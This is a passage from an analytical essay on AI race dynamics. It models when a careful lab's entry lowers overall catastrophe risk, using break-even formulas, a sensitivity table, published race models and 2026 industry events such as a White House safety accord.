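A careful lab's entry could make its rivals safer, which supporters of such labs often call a "race to the top". If one lab adopts a precaution, its rivals may have to match it to keep their customers and staff and to satisfy regulators. In the worked model, this would lower r, and the entrant would get credit for making other labs' victories safer as well as its own.

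The benefit could be large. An entrant as dangerous as its rivals were before it joined (c = 30 per cent) would normally raise the risk by 1.43 percentage points. But if its presence cut the incumbents' risk from 30 to 27.5 per cent, joining would not raise the risk. Almost any lab could justify joining the race if it had that much influence on its rivals.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did, which is the best evidence that a careful lab can influence its rivals' safety practices. Anthropic may deserve only part of the credit, because all three companies were under public pressure after ChatGPT and might have written something similar anyway. All three also later weakened their pledges to pause, which suggests that labs copy each other when they loosen commitments as well as when they adopt them.

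This is roughly what we would expect from the race models. A lab can easily copy a filter against bioweapons requests, and may win customers by doing so. But if a rival spends six months on testing, a lab that does the same gives up a chance to overtake it. Competition therefore spreads precautions that take little time, while those that matter most near the finish are likely to be slow. A race to the top could raise every lab's score on a safety index while barely changing r.

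A careful lab at the front can also argue for limits on everyone. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, a few days after an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety concerns, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), and he told CBS News that the "exponential" pace of development was a warning sign.

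Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the call. That is more than the 2023 open letter achieved. A chief executive whose company has something to lose by slowing down is a more persuasive advocate than an outsider, which is a benefit of having a careful lab near the front.

But it is hard to say how much Amodei changed anyone's mind, since Hassabis had already spoken in favour of a joint pause in January. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies' calls for industry-wide rules may be partly self-interested, because shared limits relieve each firm of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. Amodei's proposal is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. That self-interest also makes an agreement look more achievable, since even a company that cared only about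 profit might sign one.

Seventeen days after the essay, the companies signed a much weaker agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not limit speed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and include oversight by company boards as well as the controls and audits.

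Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States will continue to let its major developers regulate themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, bluntly summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," which is close to the opposite of what Amodei had asked for.

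The audits could still help. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut safety because each gains by going slightly below the others, and a minimum standard for all teams would remove that incentive. If auditors could hold three teams to a safety level of one half, the risk would be 50 per cent instead of 67, as low as it was with two teams. The largest improvement would probably come from companies such as xAI, which signed the accord despite having one of the lowest safety grades. But a voluntary standard leaves the incentive in place, and a lab that fell short near the end of the race might win before any auditor reported it.

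Chen reports that critics of the accord fear the largest labs are using safety concerns to write rules whose costs they can absorb and smaller competitors can't. A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general has urged Congress to pass laws on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition. If the critics are right about the effect, the rules would leave fewer labs competing, which most of the race models suggest would make the race safer. The rules would also keep out the next careful lab and protect the labs already in the race, whether or not they are careful.

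So far, Anthropic has influenced mostly its rivals' published policies, product safeguards and public statements, while the competitive pressure it adds has affected their release dates and spending on chips. Both affect a lab's risk at the finish, but if they conflict in the last few months, a rival only weeks behind will probably affect the lab's decisions more than a policy it can rewrite. An entrant with c = 15 per cent lowers risk only if its net effect is to raise the incumbents' risk by less than 1.25 points. This is more plausible if rivals trust the entrant to hold back than if they expect it to match them.

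## Which parameter values make each effect dominate

In the worked model, joining lowers the risk only if the careful lab's own risk, c, is below 20 per cent. That threshold assumes that the incumbents keep the same speed and level of care, that waiting cuts everyone's risk by about a tenth a year, and that the first lab to finish settles the outcome. No real race will fit all of these assumptions, and the threshold is much more sensitive to some than to others.

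### A general break-even formula

Suppose the entrant's arrival changes the incumbents' total arrival rate from L to L − dl, where d is displacement, and changes their risk from r to r′. Then:

Risk after entry = ((L − dl) × r′ + l × c) / (L − dl + l + g)

Setting this equal to R0, the risk without the entrant, gives the break-even risk:

c* = R0 + d × (r′ − R0) − (L / l) × (r′ − r)

Joining lowers the risk if c is below c*, because the effect on who wins is then larger than the effect on speed. Above c*, the effect on speed is larger and joining raises the risk.

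When the incumbents don't react, the threshold is just R0, or 20 per cent. The middle term raises the threshold if the entrant replaces some of the incumbents' speed, and lowers it if the incumbents speed up. The last term lowers the threshold if the incumbents become less careful.

The remaining parameter is w, the chance that the outcome depends only on how careful the first builder is. Suppose that otherwise an incumbent finishes right behind the entrant and is as dangerous as if it had won. The risk if the entrant wins is then wc + (1 − w)r, which must be below the threshold instead of c.

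Each row of the table changes one parameter and leaves the rest at d = 0, g = 0.1, r′ = 30 per cent and w = 100 per cent. The last three columns give the effects in percentage points for the entrant with c = 15 per cent. The aggregate-speed column includes any change in the incumbents' care. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| What changes | Value | Break-even risk (c*) | Winner-identity effect | Aggregate-speed effect | Net change |
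|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 20% | −2.07 | +1.36 | −0.71 |
| Displacement (d) | 1 | 30% | −2.50 | 0 | −2.50 |
| | 0.5 | 25% | −2.26 | +0.73 | −1.54 |
| | −0.8 | 12% | −1.82 | +2.21 | +0.38 |
| | −2 | 0% | −1.55 | +3.21 | +1.67 |
| Safety progress (g) | 0 | 30% | −3.00 | 0 | −3.00 |
| | 0.2 | 15% | −1.58 | +1.58 | 0 |
| | 0.4 | 10% | −1.08 | +1.46 | +0.38 |
| Incumbents' risk after entry (r′) | 29% | 24% | −2.00 | +0.71 | −1.29 |
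| | 31% | 16% | −2.14 | +2.00 | −0.14 |
| | 35% | 0% | −2.43 | +4.57 | +2.14 |
| Decisive winner (w) | 80% | 17.5% | −1.66 | +1.37 | −0.29 |
| | 50% | 10% | −1.04 | +1.39 | +0.36 |
| | 40% | 5% | −0.83 | +1.40 | +0.57 |

### When rivals slow down or speed up

If the incumbents' risk stays at r, the formula for displacement is simple:

c*/r = (L + dg) / (L + g)

With the worked model's numbers, each 0.1 increase in displacement, d, raises the threshold by one percentage point. At d = 1, all the entrant's speed comes at its rivals' expense, so the race ends no sooner and entry helps if the entrant is at all safer than its rivals. If the incumbents instead speed up by a fifth, d is −0.8 and the threshold falls to 12 per cent. If they speed up by half, even an entrant that could never cause a catastrophe brings no net benefit, because the time everyone loses offsets the benefit of the races it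 wins.

Displacement, d, stays below 1 even if a newcomer takes all its chips and researchers from rivals. In the earlier example, four labs each gave up a fifth of their resources to a newcomer, and because of diminishing returns the five labs together were 12 per cent faster than the four had been. Displacement was therefore only 0.47, and the threshold was 24.7 per cent. The shift from safety to speed that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe would lower displacement further and raise r′.

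A lab can displace its rivals and also provoke them to work harder. Suppose an entrant takes enough from the incumbents to give a displacement of 0.5. If they respond by working a tenth harder with what they have left, displacement falls to 0.15 and the threshold is 21.5 per cent. If they work a fifth harder, displacement falls to −0.2 and the threshold is 18 per cent. The threshold can therefore be near 20 per cent despite a strong reaction, provided that the entrant took much of what it needed from the labs that reacted.

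The size of the reaction depends on how much a head start is worth, which Gan varies for three labs. If a month's lead improves a lab's odds of the main prize half as much as in the standard case, the labs put 8 per cent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50, and the last stretch of development takes 29 months instead of 18. If a month's lead improves the odds twice as much, they put in 95 per cent and finish in under 15 months. A careful lab therefore does the most harm by speeding up the race when customers and investors flock to whoever is ahead, which is also when it most needs to keep up.

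### How much waiting is worth

With no displacement and no change in the incumbents' care, the threshold is r × L / (L + g), which can also be written as:

c*/r = 1 / (1 + g × average wait)

The average wait is the time the incumbents would have taken on their own, which is five years in the worked model. The threshold is strict only when the rate of safety progress multiplied by the average wait is large, because this product measures how much safety work an early finish would cut off.

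Gan's model has much faster safety progress and a much shorter wait than the worked model, so its figures provide a rough check. In Gan's model, a year of safety research adds 1.03 units of knowledge, and three labs need 18 months. If we treat 18 months as the average wait, the rate of safety progress multiplied by the wait is about 1.5, and c* is 39 per cent of r, compared with 67 per cent in the worked model. For incumbents at 30 per cent, the entrant would have to be below 12 per cent.

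That is somewhat too strict, because it ignores the longer exposure to existing systems. Once this exposure is subtracted, one more month lowers the total hazard by about 6 per cent, equivalent to a g of about 0.7 a year. The threshold is then about 48 per cent of r, so the entrant would have to be roughly twice as safe as its rivals.

The threshold can also be expressed in time. A safer winner is worth a certain number of years' delay, and at break-even this number is:

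Years of delay = ln(1 + g/L) / g

In the worked model, an entrant lowers risk only if its finishing today would be at least as safe as an incumbent finishing four years from now. With Gan's rates, the delay is about 11 months. The delay can never be longer than the average wait.

People find this comparison easier to make than estimating c and r separately. On the forum LessWrong, hunterjay guessed in *hunterjay's shortform* that having Anthropic reach self-improving AI before Google DeepMind was worth about two years, and before xAI about five. In a later comment, hunterjay reduced the guesses to four months and a year. hunterjay calls the numbers "vibes", and the large revision shows how rough they are. Still, the first guesses fall on either side of the worked model's four-year threshold, and the later ones on either side of the 11-month threshold implied by Gan's rates. In both cases,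 Anthropic would have met the threshold by displacing xAI but not by displacing DeepMind.

If waiting had no value, the table's result for g = 0 would apply, and any safety gap would be enough for joining to lower total risk. This case is plausible. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that disaster happens when the technology crosses an unknown level, whatever the date. In their model, finishing earlier does no harm by itself, and the effect of competition depends on whether it carries the labs further than one lab would have gone alone. If waiting added risk, even a lab slightly more dangerous than its rivals could lower total risk by ending the race sooner.

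The published models disagree on what labs would do if safety research sped up. In Gan's model, they race harder. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes it easier for two firms to hold each other to a safe pace. Their firms face no danger below the safety threshold, so faster safety research lets them grow more quickly without risk. But the firms may still race even if safety research is almost as fast as AI development can be. An entrant that raised g by studying frontier models would therefore get more than the direct benefit if Fudenberg and Koh are right, and less if Gan is. Gan's assumption seems closer to the present, when no lab can show that its newest system is free of danger.

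### Why a small lab's influence can outweigh its own wins

The incumbents' care has a larger effect on the threshold than anything else in the table. With d = 0, the formula becomes:

c* = R0 − (L / l) × (r′ − r)

The ratio L / l is four, because the incumbents win four races for every one that the entrant wins. Each extra percentage point of risk among the incumbents therefore lowers the threshold by four points. One extra point lowers it from 20 to 16 per cent, and five lower it to zero. One point less raises it to 24 per cent.

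For a small lab the ratio is far larger. An entrant with c = 15 per cent and a tenth of the usual speed wins about one race in 41, and those wins lower the overall risk by 0.08 percentage points. A fall of an eighth of a point in the incumbents' risk, from 30 to 29.875 per cent, would double this benefit, and an equal rise would cancel it. The incumbents would also cancel it by speeding up by 1.25 per cent. The case for a small careful lab therefore rests almost entirely on its influence. If it publishes a test that everyone adopts, it will lower the risk by more than it could by winning. Its own care will make little difference, however, if its fundraising causes one large rival to hurry.

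Small labs may also provoke small reactions. If incumbents respond in proportion to a newcomer's speed, the lab's size again doesn't change which effect dominates. But a lab's influence doesn't have to be proportional to its speed. A safety method spreads as easily from a lab of fifty people as from one of five thousand, while rivals probably worry much more about the larger lab.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests one way a newcomer could make rivals more careful without outrunning them, which is a windfall clause, a promise to share very large profits. The paper uses the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. With n equal firms and enmity e, each firm's average payoff is the chance of a safe outcome multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. For five firms at full enmity, the multiplier is 0.2. If sharing halved their enmity, the multiplier would rise to 0.6, so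 each firm would have three times as much to lose from a disaster.

The opposite danger is a careful lab that is strong enough to worry its rivals but not careful enough to offset their reaction. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this possibility by modelling a subsidy for one lab's computing power. Each lab in their model divides its computing power between performance and safety, and its chance of winning is its share of total performance, much like the shares of arrival rates in the worked model. Labs can disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, and a lab that thinks it is harder counts as more safety-conscious.

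In Jensen and colleagues' model, subsidising a lab that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors usually makes a disaster less likely, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more so often makes it more likely. This closely matches the worked model, in which the entrant with c = 25 per cent raises the risk despite being safer than its rivals. The agreement carries some weight because the two models reach it through different mechanisms. Jensen and colleagues' model leaves out time, so a subsidy can't do harm by cutting safety research short, and instead does it by changing how the labs divide their computing power. But their labs can't enter or leave the race, so the comparison with a new lab is only an analogy.

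They also find that size can matter in a way the worked model doesn't capture. As one lab's computing power gets cheaper, safety at first declines if better performance makes a system harder to secure. Once the subsidy is so large that nobody else can realistically compete, the favoured lab can concentrate on safety, and the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 per cent. A careful lab might therefore increase risk when it is a strong contender but reduce it when it is far ahead. This result assumes that the reward for winning is fixed. A leader that kept gaining from better performance would have less reason to concentrate on safety.

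In Jensen and colleagues' model, extra computing power also makes systems more dangerous if the difficulty of securing them grows fast enough with performance. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and every 1 per cent of extra performance makes a system 2 per cent less safe. A lab that quadruples the computing power it uses for both then halves its odds of avoiding a disaster, for example from 4 to 1 (80 per cent) to 2 to 1 (67 per cent). An entrant that persuades manufacturers to build more chips for the whole field would raise r′ in this way, even if no rival felt any pressure to cut corners.

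Higher standards would help even if rivals responded by racing harder. When Gan raises every lab's safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which is all the computing power that remains, but the risk still falls from 75 to 54 per cent. A newcomer that got its competitors to devote five times as much of their computing power to safety would have justified its entry on that ground alone, but nothing in the record of OpenAI or Anthropic shows an influence on that scale.

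### How decisive the first finish has to be

The smallest w at which joining does no harm is:

w = (r − c*) / (r − c)

An entrant with c = 5 per cent is six times as safe as its rivals. For its entry to lower risk, w has to exceed 40 per cent if the rivals don't react and 72 per cent if they speed up by a fifth. For an entrant with c = 15 per cent, w has to exceed 67 per cent if the rivals don't react. If they speed up by a fifth, its entry doesn't lower risk even if the winner's care is certain to be decisive.

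These requirements are strict because the formula assumes an incumbent is right behind the entrant. If the incumbents needed their usual five years after the entrant's win, safety research would often solve the problem first. The entrant with c = 5 per cent would then need a w of only 10 per cent when its rivals don't react. With public models in late 2026 only months apart, the stricter figure is closer to the truth.

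Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the winner of a race to AGI might well not gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else). If they are right, w is low and the winner-identity effect is weak. But rivals would also have less to fear from losing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the loser of a safe race gets a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is close to zero, losing is almost as good as winning, so nobody has much reason to neglect safety to come first.

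w and the rivals' reaction probably move together. When the winner takes control of everything, the winner's care matters most and rivals have the most reason to hurry. We therefore shouldn't combine the most favourable row for w with the most favourable row for displacement.

### Small changes in several assumptions at once

Moderate errors can together change the threshold a lot. If w is 80 per cent and the entrant's arrival makes its rivals a tenth faster and raises their risk from 30 to 30.5 per cent, the threshold falls to just under 10 per cent. If the rivals instead become a tenth slower and their risk falls to 29.5 per cent, the threshold is 25 per cent.

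A lab with c = 15 per cent should join in one of these cases and stay out in the other. Nobody could tell the two cases apart in advance, and doing so afterwards would be hard, because half a percentage point of risk is far too small for any safety index or model test to detect. Only a lab with a risk below a third of its rivals' should join in both cases.

### Early or late, and against few rivals or many

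A careful lab does the most harm through speed when it joins early against few rivals. If there were one incumbent instead of four, with the same arrival rate of 0.05, the average wait would be 20 years and the threshold would be 10 per cent. The entrant with c = 15 per cent would win half of all races, but its entry would still raise the risk by 1.25 points because it would cut the average wait by ten years. With two incumbents, its entry would not change the risk. With eight, the threshold would be 24 per cent, and its entry would lower the risk by 0.82 points.

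The reactions mostly have effects in the same direction. Under Gan's formula, a lone lab has no rival for the prize and bears all the danger it creates, so it would choose the coordinated pace, which carries a 6 per cent risk. The second lab therefore adds by far the most risk, at 47 percentage points, compared with 22 for the third and six for the fourth.

The exception is the model in which Polborn finds that extra players reduce recklessness. If a fifth lab made the incumbents in the worked model safer by the same proportion as in Polborn's, their risk would fall from 30 to 26 per cent. Adding a fifth lab that was no safer than the incumbents had been would then lower the overall risk from 20 to 18.5 per cent, even though it made no difference who won. This is the only published result that would favour almost any newcomer, and Polborn's later work suggests the opposite.

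A lab that joins a small field may also attract others. In the forum discussion *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, one commenter suggests that Anthropic may not bring powerful AI closer by itself, since several companies are already racing, but may lead more companies and nations to race openly for AGI. The commenter argues that so few labs are trying that one more makes the goal seem more real. In the worked model, attracting one ordinary lab counts as a displacement of −1 and halves the threshold to 10 per cent. A one-in-five chance of attracting such a lab lowers the threshold to 18 per cent.

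In a large field, however, rivals are less likely to follow a careful lab's example. Gan calculates that when one of N labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. That multiple is zero for two labs, three for three, eight for four and 15 for five. If the prize is worth less than that, rivals gain by speeding up. Gan assumes a prize worth three times what each lab keeps. With that prize, a single rival would slow down too, two rivals would hardly react to a small slowdown, and three or more would have reason to speed up.

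Late entry usually favours the winner-identity effect, because there is less time left for the new lab to take away by speeding up the race. If the incumbents are on average ten years from finishing, a careful lab needs a risk below 15 per cent to lower the overall risk by joining. If they are 18 months away, it needs a risk below 26 per cent. Even if a careful lab had already joined and lowered the incumbents' average risk to 27 per cent, a second careful lab joining at the later date would only need a risk below 23.5 per cent.

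But a late entrant has little chance of winning, and it adds pressure when the danger is greatest. Gan puts three quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month race, when capabilities advance fastest. A newcomer that made the leaders cut their testing in those months would raise r′ while most of the danger was still ahead. An early entrant has years to set standards, but in that time it could also draw in money, chips and competitors.

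By these measures, OpenAI's entry in 2015 was harder to justify than Anthropic's in 2021. OpenAI had few serious rivals and advanced AI still seemed far off, so it needed a larger safety gap to justify entering, and its rivals' likely reaction also counted against it. Anthropic joined a larger field and took its founders from a competitor, OpenAI. It needed a smaller safety gap, but its actual gap was probably smaller too, because OpenAI was among the more careful labs.

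### If arrival rates are not constant

The neat thresholds come from the constant arrival rates. Without them, the comparison is still between the entrant's risk when it wins and the risk at the date when an incumbent would have finished instead. If the incumbents don't react:

c*/r = average share of risk left after the extra time they would have needed

With constant rates, the extra time averages five years and the formula gives a threshold of 20 per cent. If the runner-up would always have finished a year later, the threshold is 27 per cent, or 11 per cent with Gan's rate of learning. The closer the runner-up is, the closer the threshold gets to 30 per cent.

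In a close race, then, nearly any safer lab passes this test, and the harm from speed appears elsewhere. It lies in how far the entrant has moved the finishing date of the whole field. When the entrant and the runner-up would finish at almost the same time, the two effects cancel at roughly:

Years brought forward = chance of winning × (r − c)/r / g

An entrant that wins a fifth of races and is half as dangerous as its rivals lowers the average winner's risk by a tenth. Finishing a year sooner raises every winner's risk by about a tenth. This entrant can therefore bring the finish forward by about a year before it does net harm. For a lab with c = 25 per cent, the limit is about four months. In the constant-rate race, the limits were 16 and seven months, because a year of delay reduces risk a little less when the finishing dates are scattered. With Gan's rate of learning, the limit for the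 half-as-dangerous lab would be only about five weeks.

The results at the extremes hold even if the rates aren't constant. A lab always lowers the risk if it takes wins from more dangerous rivals without changing any finishing dates, or if waiting has no value and the lab is safer than its rivals by any amount. The multiplier on the rivals' care also still applies, because L / l is the odds against the entrant winning. It will be roughly four for any lab that wins one race in five, whatever the pattern of finishing dates.

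The threshold is no longer fixed at 20 per cent and depends on the entrant's size and starting date. A lab that wins narrowly needs to be only slightly safer than the runner-up to lower risk, but the required difference is large if it wins by years, because safety research could have continued during those years.
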